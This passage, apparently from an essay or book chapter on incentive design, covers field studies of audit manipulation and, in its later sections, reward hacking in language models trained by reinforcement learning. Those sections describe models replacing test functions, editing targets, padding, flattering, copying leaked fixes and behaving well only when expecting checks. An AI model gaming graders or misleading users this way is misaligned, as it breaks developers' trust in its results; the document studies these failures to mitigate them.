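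Officials mainly risked embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a village meeting, and defeat at the next election. Olken found the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. He estimated that making an audit certain would reduce missing spending there to about 6 percent. This agrees with Becker's formula, in which a larger penalty makes each audit more effective.

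The auditors appear to have been fairly honest. The villages they marked higher for administration also had less money missing, according to the independent engineers. The programme paid about $335 for each audit, and Olken put the net benefit at roughly $250 per village, a figure that depends on several assumptions about the value of a longer-lasting road. He also suggests that a 25 or 50 percent chance of an audit might have been better value, because the cost of auditing rises in proportion to the number of audits, while the deterrent effect may level off, as it did in a study he cites of call-centre monitoring.

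Officials adapted to the audits by hiring more of their relatives. The audit agency had written to tell each village what it would examine, and it did not check who had been hired. In the audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in the other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30 percent of all households had such work. Officials may have shifted from stealing money to giving jobs to relatives, or they may have been anxious and wanted workers they could trust. Olken leans towards the first explanation, partly because audits did not significantly increase hiring among villagers with many other social ties, but he calls the evidence suggestive. The extra hiring did not cancel the fall in missing money, which the engineers measured separately.

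The simple cost function in the example excludes this kind of displacement, as well as competition between tasks. If two ways of taking money are substitutes, auditing one makes the other more attractive, so an evaluation of only the audited one will overstate the benefit of auditing.

The trial also tested whether villagers could act as monitors. In some villages, the researchers distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials presented their accounts. Missing wages fell by between 14 and 22 percentage points, depending on the specification, but missing materials did not fall. Since materials made up most of the spending, total losses hardly changed. Olken's explanation is that workers had a personal interest in their own wages, whereas everyone would have shared the benefit of checking the gravel.

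The researchers added anonymous comment forms to the invitations in another group of villages. The forms reduced missing spending when schools distributed them but had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads did. The heads seem to have given the forms mainly to villagers who supported the project. People can therefore manipulate a monitoring system too if they can choose who reports on them.

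In a reanalysis also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) find that villagers' participation did substantially reduce missing spending where there was no audit, but that this effect disappeared where there was one. They argue that credible official monitoring discourages citizens from doing their own. If so, the measured effect of an audit already includes the loss of some informal checking.

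### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indonesian auditors worked for the government, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution chose and paid the private auditors whose reports they had to submit each year. An auditor who reported a violation therefore risked losing the client. Auditors and factory managers told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. This was less than the cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors had presumably skipped some of them.

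For two years, the researchers and the state regulator changed these arrangements for about half of 473 plants, selected at random. Each of these plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

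The researchers also repeated some readings at the plants still under the old arrangements, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported particulates from boiler chimneys as within the legal limit at 93 percent of these plants, and in a narrow band just below it at 73 percent. In the repeat readings, 59 percent of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

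Under the new arrangements, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under these arrangements was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because water pollution fell.

That reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the proportion of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports made every offender more likely to be caught, but only the worst were likely to be punished severely.

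The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. A higher fee without checks would only give the auditor more money to keep or share with the client, and checks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay, because the pollution levels that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. But the researchers did not randomise this change, so something else at the same time might explain the jump.

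Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups, and the same firm reported more violations where the new rules applied. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms, and it did not make firms honest everywhere. Firms whose work had recently been checked did report more accurately at plants outside the scheme, perhaps because they began to expect checks there too, but Duflo and colleagues describe this evidence as tentative.

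The factories do not seem to have evaded the audits by diluting their waste, since the volume of their effluent did not change. Air pollution also did not rise as water pollution fell. However, the final survey measured the same pollutants as the audits, so it would have missed a shift to other pollutants. The trial also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineering colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors, a danger the researchers mention.

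### Removing the opportunity

A hardened instrument makes falsification difficult or impossible instead of punishing it afterwards. Suppose a hardened instrument doubles the cost of any given amount of falsification. The agent then falsifies 2 units instead of 4, wasting 4 instead of 8, and the surplus rises from 0 to 4. If it instead multiplies the cost by ten, the agent falsifies only 0.4 units and the surplus is 7.2. These gains do not depend on catching anyone, so they are the same however little the agent could afford to lose. The principal has to subtract the price of the instrument from these gains, and pays it whether or not the agent would have cheated.

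Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic (2014), in *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation*, analyse a richer model in which a manager can inflate reported earnings at a personal cost that depends on how effective the firm's governance is. In the model, a higher cost leads to less manipulation, more real output and a higher firm value, though the best contract still ties pay less strongly to reported earnings than it would if manipulation were impossible.

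Hidden checks also remove an opportunity. A hidden check is a test whose content the agent does not know when it acts. A teacher can make pupils memorise the answers to particular questions only if she knows what the questions will be. If the examiners replace them with new ones, the memorised answers earn no marks, and nobody needs to prove what the teacher did or decide how to punish her. In the example, such a test would reduce the score from falsification from 5 points per unit to zero. (Secrecy can also discourage an agent from working only on the tested part of a job, but that is a remedy for distortion.)

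With a random audit, the agent may know exactly what the auditor will examine, as the Indonesian officials did, but not whether the audit will happen. That uncertainty deters manipulation only if detection has consequences. A hidden check needs no penalty, but it works only while its content stays secret, and teachers will soon learn test questions that are reused every year.

The two can be combined. Plants in Gujarat knew in advance when an auditor would visit, so they could have run their pollution controls harder on that day. The engineering colleges visited unannounced, which made such preparation more difficult.

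### New York's Regents examinations

The clearest field evidence for removing the opportunity to manipulate a measure comes from the Regents examinations, which pupils in New York State must pass to finish high school. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied a series of reforms that ended the manipulation of these scores in New York City.

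Pupils needed at least 55 points out of 100 in five core subjects for the most basic diploma, and 65 for the more prestigious Regents diploma. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, including essays and other open questions that required judgement. Only the markers had the chart for converting marks into final scores. A pupil therefore could not aim for exactly 65, but a teacher could see that a paper had fallen just short and add a mark to an essay.

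Schools had to re-score mathematics and science papers that received between 60 and 64, just below the pass mark of 65, to make sure that the scores were accurate. Passing papers were not re-scored, so the check could only increase the number of passes. The rule therefore gave teachers an opportunity to inflate scores, although manipulation also occurred in subjects where the rule did not apply.

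Dee and colleagues detected the manipulation from the distribution of scores, which had too few just below each cutoff and too many at or just above it. They estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40 percent of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6 percent of all tests. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring such papers, and manipulation fell by about 80 percent. In 2012 teachers from other schools marked the papers at a few central sites, and the manipulation disappeared.

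These reforms were not a randomised experiment, but manipulation fell sharply with the first and vanished with the second. Another explanation would have to account for why the surplus of scores at exactly 55 and 65 suddenly disappeared. Neither reform relied on detecting or punishing individual teachers.

It also did not matter why the teachers had inflated the marks. School accountability rules and performance pay did not seem to explain the manipulation, and Dee and colleagues conclude that an important motive was altruism, the wish to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Cutting the teachers' bonuses would probably have had little effect on that motive. A penalty might have worked, but the authorities would first have had to prove that a generous mark for an essay was dishonest.

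Accurate scores left some pupils worse off. An inflated score had raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, and the reforms removed that advantage. It had also reduced the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because pupils pushed over the cutoff moved on without properly understanding the introductory material. Dee and colleagues also cite a study from Romania, where cameras in examination rooms reduced fraud but led to fewer poor pupils entering college.

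The surplus of scores at the cutoffs disappeared, which shows that teachers stopped adjusting finished papers, but this is weaker evidence about other forms of help. A teacher who hinted at answers during the examination could not have known exactly how many marks each pupil needed, so the hints would have raised scores more generally, without leaving a cluster at 55 or 65.

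## Which remedies help with both faults, and which fail on the wrong one?

The remedies described so far seem to form two overlapping groups. Weaker incentives, additional measures and subjective evaluation correct distortion, while audits, hardened instruments and hidden checks prevent manipulation. The groups overlap because the two faults are closely related in the algebra. Gibbs and colleagues point out that foreseeable manipulation is a special case of distortion, since falsification is one more action that the score weights wrongly.

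The numerical example can show this if we add falsification as a third axis on the graph. The value arrow is then (4, 3, 0) and the score arrow is (5, 0, 5), and the angle between them widens from about 37 degrees to about 56. A remedy that works for a wide angle whatever its cause should help with either fault, but one that finds or prevents false readings can help only if there are false readings.

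| Remedy | If the score is true but partial | If the agent can falsify the score |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker incentive | Reduces overwork on the measured task | Reduces falsification |
| Additional measure | Helps if it weights the tasks differently | Helps if it is harder to falsify |
| Subjective evaluation | Helps if the evaluator sees the omitted work | Helps if the evaluator notices the falsification |
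| Hidden criteria | Can make the agent cover more of the job | Help if the agent must know the criteria in order to falsify |
| Audit with a penalty | Finds nothing to correct | Helps if the expected penalty is large enough |
| Hardened instrument | Changes nothing | Makes falsification costlier or impossible |

### Weaker incentives

When the agent can falsify, a bonus rate of *b* induces 5*b* units of the first task and 5*b* units of falsification. The surplus is

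*S*(*b*) = 20*b* − 25*b*²,

where 20*b* is the value of the real work and 25*b*² is the cost of both kinds of effort. The surplus is highest at a rate of 0.4, which is also what Baker's formula gives for the wider angle. Cutting the rate from 0.8 to 0.4 halves the agent's real work, so the surplus from the first task falls from 8 to 6. But the cost of falsification falls from 8 to 2, and the total surplus therefore rises from 0 to 4.

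Half the points are false at every rate, because a lower rate makes the agent cut real work and falsification in the same proportion. The principal still gains from the lower rate, because the last units of real work were worth little more than they cost, whereas every unit of falsification was a pure loss.

The harder the score is to falsify, the less the principal should cut the rate. If falsification costs *c* times as much as the same amount of real work, the best rate is 0.8*c*/(*c* + 1) and the surplus is 8*c*/(*c* + 1). Raising *c* from 1 to 2 increases the best rate from 0.4 to 0.53 and the surplus from 4 to 5.33. When *c* is 10, the best rate is 0.73 and the surplus is 7.27. A principal who makes a score harder to falsify should therefore also raise the bonus rate, or part of the benefit will be lost.

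The model of earnings manipulation by Beyer and colleagues has the same structure, with costs that rise with the square of productive effort and the square of manipulation. It adds the difficulty that the manager knows how productive he is before the firm hires him, but the shareholders do not. A weaker incentive is better in this model too, but pay still rises with reported earnings, and rises faster at higher levels.

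Goldman and Slezak (2006), in *An equilibrium model of incentive contracts in the presence of information manipulation*, study pay in company stock, which in their model induces managers to work but also to divert the firm's resources into misrepresenting its performance. Falsification in the numerical example wastes only the agent's effort, but here it also uses up shareholders' money, which is a further reason to limit the incentive. Goldman and Slezak also show that policies meant to reduce misrepresentation can lower a firm's value or make its reports more inflated, and they apply the model to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law of 2002 on corporate reporting. Neither harmful effect can occur in the numerical example, where making falsification harder always raises the best surplus and reduces the amount of falsification. The example evidently leaves out some of the effects of hardening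 a measure.

Not every model leads to weaker incentives. In *Managerial Compensation and Stock Price Manipulation* (Schroth, 2018), owners allow managers who are more inclined to manipulate the short-term stock price to push for stronger, shorter-term incentives. These managers work harder and manipulate more, but may not produce higher profits. If firms behave this way, strong incentives in a company where people manipulate the figures do not prove that the owners overlooked the problem.

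A moderate rate is also a reasonable choice, and the safest of the remedies, when the principal does not know whether the agent can falsify. A rate of 0.8 yields a surplus of 8 if the agent cannot falsify and 0 if it can, while a rate of 0.4 yields 6 and 4. If the two cases are equally likely, the best rate is about 0.53, which yields 7.11 and 3.56, each within 1 of the best attainable surplus for that case.

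### Hidden criteria

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which part the examiners would test. Ederer and colleagues cite him along with several modern proposals for secrecy. Two researchers on England's National Health Service, for instance, recommended more randomness in how hospitals were assessed, because hospitals had learned to game a published list of indicators. American law schools also gamed the published formula behind the *U.S. News* rankings. Some cut their full-time intake to raise the median entrance score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment rate.

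Ederer and colleagues examine this idea in a model of distortion. An agent has two tasks, and the principal can score both. One task is easier for the agent, and only the agent knows which. The principal needs a reasonable amount of both. If it pays the same for each, the agent does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would solve the problem, but the principal does not know which task that is. Offering a choice of two contracts does not help, because an agent will choose the contract that pays more for the task it finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced contracts, each with fixed rates on the two scores, can induce both types of agent to work on both tasks.

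The principal can do better by tossing a coin and keeping the result from the agent until the work is finished. In the simplest version, the coin selects one task, for which the principal pays *β* per point, and the other earns nothing. An agent who has neglected the dearer task will be poorly paid if the coin selects it. Because the agent is averse to risk, an extra pound is worth more to it in that event than in the other. With the utility function in the model, it is worth exp(*rβ*(*e*₁ − *e*₂)) times as much, where *r* is the agent's aversion to risk and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are its efforts on the cheaper and the dearer task. The agent goes on adding effort to the dearer task until this factor equals *λ*, the ratio of the two tasks' costs per unit of effort. The gap between the efforts is then

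*e*₁ − *e*₂ = ln *λ* / (*rβ*).

Suppose the costlier task costs 20 percent more and *β* is 2.2. An agent with a risk aversion of 1 does 0.50 units of the cheaper task and 0.42 of the costlier one, a nearly even split. With a risk aversion of only 0.1, the agent does 0.91 units of the cheaper task and 0.08 of the costlier one. An agent who is indifferent to risk does none of the costlier task, because the coin is equally likely to select either task and the cheaper one therefore has the better expected return.

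This balance costs the principal more, because the agent bears more risk and has to be paid for it. The risk comes partly from the coin and partly from luck in the scores, since pay now depends on a single score and errors in the two can no longer offset each other. Ederer and colleagues show that an announced contract can always produce the same total effort, weighted by its cost, with less risk. Secrecy is worthwhile only if the better balance is worth more than the added risk. Secrecy is never worthwhile if the principal already knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent finds both equally easy, if the agent is not risk-averse enough to work on both, or if the principal's need for balance is weaker than the agent's preference between the tasks.

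Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy is more likely to benefit the principal when the agent's preference is weak, when the agent is substantially averse to risk, and when luck either has little effect on the scores or affects both in the same way. In some limiting cases the principal does almost as well as if it knew the agent's preference. The comparison covers only contracts that pay a fixed rate per point after the coin toss. A sufficiently complex announced contract could do even better, but it would be hard to write and harder for the agent to understand.

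An examiner faces a slightly different problem, because a test cannot cover the whole course. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks when the examiner should announce what will be on it. A simple version of the argument does not assume that pupils are averse to risk. Suppose that a course has ten topics, that the test covers two of them, and that learning a tested topic is worth 10 units of effort to a pupil. If the examiner announces the two topics, the pupil learns them as long as each takes less than 10 units. If the examiner keeps them secret, each topic has a one in five chance of being on the test, so the expected value of learning it is 2 units. Both a pupil who needs 1 unit per topic and one who needs 5 would learn two topics for an announced test, but if the topics are secret, the first will learn all ten and the second will learn none.

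If a test covers *m* of *n* topics and the reward for each is *R*, keeping the tested topics secret makes people learn more when a topic costs less than *Rm*/*n* to learn, and announcing them makes people learn more when the cost is between *Rm*/*n* and *R*. Lazear concludes that people who find learning costly should have their incentives concentrated on a few known requirements. He compares the problem with deterring drivers from speeding. An expensive test will cover fewer topics, which lowers the expected reward for learning each topic when the tested ones are secret.

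Secrecy works against manipulation for another reason, which does not require the agent to dislike risk. Suppose that falsification in the numerical example means memorising the answers to known questions, and that the principal replaces half the questions with new ones. Each unit of falsification then earns 2.5 points instead of 5. At a bonus rate of 0.8, the agent falsifies 2 units instead of 4, which wastes 2 instead of 8, so the surplus rises from 0 to 6.

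How well secrecy works therefore depends on what the principal hides. New test questions make memorised answers useless, but a teacher who alters answer sheets after the test can correct answers to the new questions just as easily. Hiding the weights in a ranking offers even less protection, because a law school can raise its position by creating jobs for its graduates without knowing exactly how much employment counts, as long as it counts for something.

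### Remedies for the wrong fault

Suppose the agent cannot falsify the score, but the principal suspects otherwise and orders an audit. At a bonus rate of 0.8, the agent does 4 units of the first task and reports a score of 20. The auditor confirms the score, but the second task is still undone and the surplus is still 8, minus the cost of the audit. A larger penalty would make no difference, because the agent has done nothing to incur it. The auditor could help by examining the second task, but that would be an additional measure.

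Adding performance measures can also fail if the problem is manipulation. The table below compares several arrangements in the example, each at its best bonus rates. The added score gives 5 points for each unit of the second task.

| Measures in use | Best rates | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| First score alone, open to falsification | 0.4 | 4 |
| The same, plus a second score that the same act of falsification also raises | 0.33 and 0.13 | 4.33 |
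| The same, plus a second score that the agent can falsify separately | 0.4 and 0.3 | 6.25 |
| First score alone, hardened so that nobody can falsify it | 0.8 | 8 |
| First score open to falsification, plus a clean second score | 0.4 and 0.6 | 8.5 |
| First score hardened, plus a clean second score | 0.8 and 0.6 | 12.5 |

A second score that the agent cannot falsify adds 4.5, because the agent then does the second task. If the agent can falsify the second score as easily as the first, the principal has to halve the bonus on it, and the gain also halves, to 2.25. The gain almost disappears if a single act of falsification raises both scores, as it might if the agent could alter the database that holds them. Adding measures, however many, therefore gives little protection if they share a weakness.

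A clean second score alone yields slightly more than a hardened first score alone, even though half the points on the first score remain false. A principal who could adopt only one of these remedies would do better to clean up the second score and leave the falsification alone, although falsification is the more conspicuous fault. This depends on the value of the second task, which is 3 per unit here. If it were 2, a clean second score would add only 2, and hardening the first score would be the better choice.

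The combined gain from the two remedies equals the sum of their separate gains because effort on one task doesn't change the agent's cost of effort on the other. If the tasks competed for the agent's attention, making the first score harder to falsify could do some harm. The principal would want to raise the bonus rate from 0.4 towards 0.8, and the stronger bonus would draw effort away from the second task. The weak bonus, chosen to limit falsification, would also have protected the second task.

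### Car dealerships

The survey of car dealership managers by Gibbs and colleagues provides evidence on how firms combine these remedies. An industry consulting firm gave them access to its clients, and they sent five questionnaires to each of 1,203 dealerships: one each for the owner, the general manager, and the managers of service, new car sales and used car sales. They received 1,057 questionnaires, or 18 percent, from 326 dealerships. They found no sign that these dealerships were unusual in performance, size, location or manufacturer.

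Managers rated each of their performance measures from 1 to 5 on the questions about short-term emphasis, cooperation and manipulation, and on two more about risk. For manipulation, they rated how far the measure motivated "manipulating the measure to meet the performance target". They seem to have been willing to answer this question, since their answers varied about as much as those to the others. This may be because the survey was confidential or because, as some people in the industry suggested, dealerships take manipulation for granted.

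These managers had strong incentives. A manager could have up to three bonuses, each calculated by formula from a single measure, and the largest was typically bigger than the manager's salary. General managers who received this largest bonus earned an average of about $131,000 from it, compared with a salary of about $81,000. For nearly all managers, it depended on profit or revenue, usually their own department's.

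Dealerships paid larger bonuses on measures that managers considered better. In a statistical model that allows for managers who earned no bonus, an extra point on the scale for encouraging cooperation was associated with a bonus about $11,300 larger, and an extra point for resistance to manipulation with one about $8,800 larger. Formula bonuses were smaller where the dealership put more emphasis on customer service, and smaller for service managers than for other departments' managers. Both findings fit the theory that a firm should weaken an incentive when the measure omits important work. Contrary to the theory, dealerships gave no less weight to measures that encouraged a short-term emphasis. Gibbs and colleagues speculate that dealers may want their managers to concentrate on short-term sales.

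The size of a bonus is an imperfect indicator of how strong the incentive is, because a manager may earn a large bonus when the rate is high or when the department does well. Gibbs and colleagues used bonus size because bonus rates were not comparable across different measures and dealerships with different accounting methods. Successful manipulation would also enlarge the bonus, but this should have made bonuses larger on the measures that were easy to manipulate, and the survey found they were smaller.

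About a third of department managers were eligible for a second formula bonus. These bonuses more often depended on something narrower or broader than the department's own profit, such as sales of body parts, the profit of the whole dealership or the number of cars in stock. Unsold cars tie up the dealership's capital, a cost that department accounts generally leave out, so measuring stock can correct for that omission in the profit measure.

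To test whether firms choose extra measures to offset faults in the first, Gibbs and colleagues subtracted each manager's rating of the first measure from the rating of the second or third. The bonus tied to the extra measure was about $4,000 larger for each point by which managers rated that measure better than the first at encouraging cooperation, and about $2,500 larger for each point by which they rated it harder to manipulate. The manipulation estimate is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it is much less certain than the cooperation estimate. The published version, *Performance measure properties and incentive system design* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2009), concludes that firms are more likely to use additional measures that can reduce distortion or manipulation in the first. An added measure can therefore help with both faults, provided that it does not share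 the first one's weakness.

Dealerships also used discretionary rewards for both faults. No dealership in the sample paid a formula bonus on customer satisfaction. Those that wanted to encourage it used discretionary bonuses, which about one manager in four or five received each year. Gibbs and colleagues report in the 2004 version of the study that discretionary bonuses also seemed to reduce the incentive to manipulate. A firm cannot write a formula in advance that covers opportunistic manipulation, but a supervisor may notice signs of it later and withhold a reward.

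Promotions, raises, autonomy and continued employment can serve the same purpose. The survey asked managers how much each of these would suffer if they missed the target on a measure. Managers expected more damage to all four when the measure gave them more reason to manipulate it. The two indicators of distortion were not consistently related to the expected damage. Gibbs and colleagues interpret this difference as support for the theory, because a firm can foresee distortion and allow for it in the formula, but has to punish manipulation afterwards.

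The managers' answers could also mean that the threat of dismissal causes manipulation instead of preventing it. They were reporting what would happen if they missed a target, not if they were caught manipulating a score. Someone who expects to lose his job over a missed target has a strong reason to manipulate the figures, and may well report that the measure motivates him to do so. A survey that asks each manager about the threat and the manipulation at the same time cannot separate these explanations. To find out whether discretionary rewards deter manipulation, a researcher would have to change them in some dealerships and then check the accounts.

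## What changes when the agent is a model trained by reinforcement learning?

An employee can decide to work differently after hearing about a new bonus, whereas a language model changes when training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like those that scored well more likely. This can happen even if the model has no information about the score. Economic terms still apply fairly well, but some of the economic explanations for why a remedy works do not.

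### From a reward to an update

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the grader turns it into a reward. For some tasks, the grader can be a fixed rule. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model to reason, using rules to check whether a mathematical answer was correct and in the required format. When a rule can't judge the quality that matters, such as helpfulness, developers often use a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. DeepSeek's developers avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

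Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares several rollouts on the same task. Each rollout has an advantage,

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *r* is its reward, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect.

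Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One attempt solves the problem, one passes by replacing the test function, and two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.58. Each pass has an advantage of 0.87 and each failure has −0.87. The update therefore reinforces the false pass as strongly as the real solution.

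| Passes in a group of four | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A passing rollout has the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly and a single hack passes, that hack has an advantage of 1.5. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about larger groups: training reinforces an undetected hack most strongly when few other rollouts pass. If every rollout gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero. The group then contributes almost nothing to the update, even if every answer was wrong (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026).

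### The economic terms in training

The reward corresponds to the score, and what the developer intended corresponds to value. The power of the incentive corresponds to optimisation pressure, or how hard training pushes the model towards whatever the grader rewards. In this form of GRPO, the developer cannot increase the pressure by giving a larger reward for each pass. If a pass earned 10 instead of 1, the average and the standard deviation would also be ten times as large, and the advantages would not change. The pressure depends instead on settings such as the number of training steps, the size of each update and the penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. Some versions of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation, and in those the scale of the reward does matter.

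In the numerical example, raising the bonus rate increased the surplus up to a point and then reduced it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar pattern in training, where optimising an imperfect reward improves behaviour up to some threshold and then makes it worse.

A negative advantage is the closest equivalent of a fine, but giving a detected hack a low reward does not always produce a negative advantage. Suppose two of the four rollouts are hacks, the other two are failures, and the developer detects both hacks and changes their rewards from 1 to 0. All four rewards are now equal, so the update neither encourages nor discourages hacking. To discourage it, the developer has to score a hack below an honest failure. Li and colleagues show that a reward of −1 would exactly reverse the original advantages, giving each hack −0.87 and each failure 0.87. Because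 advantages are divided by the standard deviation, no reward, however low, can push an advantage in a group of four below −1.5.

### What limits a hack

The agent in the example stopped falsifying when the next unit cost more than it earned, but a model bears no such cost, because the developer pays for the computation and the reward often ignores it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes programming tasks in which a model can write a test function that the grader then runs. The reward has no length penalty or other incentive that would favour hacking. After Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these tasks for 80 steps, about a quarter of its rollouts were hacks.

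Training can reinforce only behaviour that occurs in a rollout, so how often the model samples a hack limits how readily training can reinforce it. A hack with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any one rollout will appear in about 15 percent of groups of 16 rollouts and about 47 percent of groups of 64.

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect studied rare hacks by training a small model to write stories about an ancient forest while secretly rewarding a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6 percent of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.3 percent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 percent and had reached 48 percent when training stopped at 100 steps. The model therefore took longer to learn the hack when the word was rarer, but still learned it. However, adding a word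 to a story is much easier than breaking a grader, so these times are a poor guide to how quickly a model would learn more elaborate hacks.

How often a model hacks at the start of training is also a poor guide to when hacking will take over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on programming tasks and recorded the first step at which at least half the rollouts were hacks. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach that point. More rollouts per task could make this happen sooner, and the learning rate and the order of the tasks also affected the timing. The choice of model may matter too. The research group EleutherAI found it harder than expected to produce hacks by reinforcement learning, and its *Investigating reward hacking* suggests that the models it used tend not to carry a hack over from one programming problem to others.

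A model can be slower to learn a hack if it can also raise its reward by getting better at the real task. In another Prime Intellect experiment, the model was given writing requirements and a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half the responses after 77 steps when the model could gradually get better at meeting the requirements. It took only 38 steps when the requirements were practically impossible to meet together, and 47 when the only requirement was trivial. The formula for the advantage suggests that the hack spread faster in these two cases because, when all the rollouts do equally well or equally badly on the real task, the hack accounts for most of the difference between their rewards.

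### Penalties without foresight

Becker's offender weighs the expected penalty before acting, but a penalty in training can work even if the developer never announces it and the model does not expect it. The penalty makes a behaviour less likely once the model has produced it and the developer has caught it. But a threat alone may achieve nothing, and a hack that escapes detection is still rewarded.

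A model can also hack without considering the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that has learned to always mark difficult tests to be skipped.

Their experiments show, however, that some models respond to what they believe about a grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders rewarded one style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. A larger difference between the copies, in the direction of the grader's preference, meant that the model's behaviour depended more on its beliefs about the grader. This difference tended to grow across versions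 of OpenAI's o3 model saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

A model of this kind might avoid a hack because it expects a penalty, much as Becker's offender would. It might also behave well only when it expects someone to check. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about what graders prefer but did not test threats of punishment, so their results suggest that deterrence is plausible but do not demonstrate it.

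An employee who falsified figures for a bonus has no reason to continue once the bonus ends, but a model's learned hack can persist after the developer closes the loophole, because training has changed the model's parameters.

When a model cheats on a task a user has given it, that does not necessarily mean its training reward was flawed. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes between this kind of cheating and undesired behaviour that a model learns from a flawed training reward. For example, a model trained with a sound reward may learn to be persistent, and may then cheat when it cannot complete a task honestly, though the essay presents this as speculation.

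### Classifying common hacks

The working test gives a fairly clear answer for some common hacks and a less clear one for others.

| Behaviour | What is true about the reading | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Padding an answer to make it longer | People do tend to rate longer answers higher | Distortion |
| Flattering the user | The user does like the answer | Distortion |
| Returning a constant that satisfies thin tests | The code does pass those tests | Distortion |
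| Replacing the test function | Nothing, because the real tests never ran | Manipulation |
| Copying a fix from the repository's history | The fix does work | Depends on the purpose of the measure |

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts padding and flattery in the same category because both exaggerate superficial features that go with high scores. If people prefer the padded or flattering answer, a reward model that predicts their preference is accurate, but the measure is distorted because the preference omits concision or truth. If the reward model gives points for length and people would not, its prediction is false and padding is manipulation. A developer can find out which has happened by asking people to rate the padded answers.

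Tests with too few cases are closer to the boundary between distortion and manipulation, as memorised examination answers were. Deng and colleagues reproduce a function that is supposed to count the ways of colouring a grid, but it stores the answers for three grid sizes and returns 0 for every other size. Someone who takes a pass to mean that the function works could call that pass false. But more test cases would expose the fault, as they would for any other incomplete solution. If the test function itself had been replaced, adding cases would not expose this, because the new cases would never run.

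A common definition of reward hacking does not separate distortion from manipulation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the solution file and the test file. The study counts a rollout as a hack if it passes the test but fails an exact check of the arithmetic. According to Li and colleagues, the usual hack in this environment is to change the target to whatever the model's expression equals. That is manipulation, but the definition would also cover a case of distortion, such as a constant that passes incomplete tests.

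A copied fix is the hardest case to classify. Some benchmarks ask a model to repair a fault in existing software. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, reports that all four agentic benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree, because a model could find reference solutions in the software's recorded history or by searching the web. The copied code passes genuine tests and may repair the fault completely. The benchmark's reading is therefore true, and need not be partial, for someone who only wants working software, but it is false for a developer who wants to know whether the model can repair software by itself.

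In training, the developer usually wants the ability as well as the answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a model trained on mathematics problems with a hint that gave away the answer. The model learned to copy the hint and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. The Laguna developers deleted the leaked history from the benchmark, which removes the opportunity, as new examination questions do.

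### Wang and Huang's model

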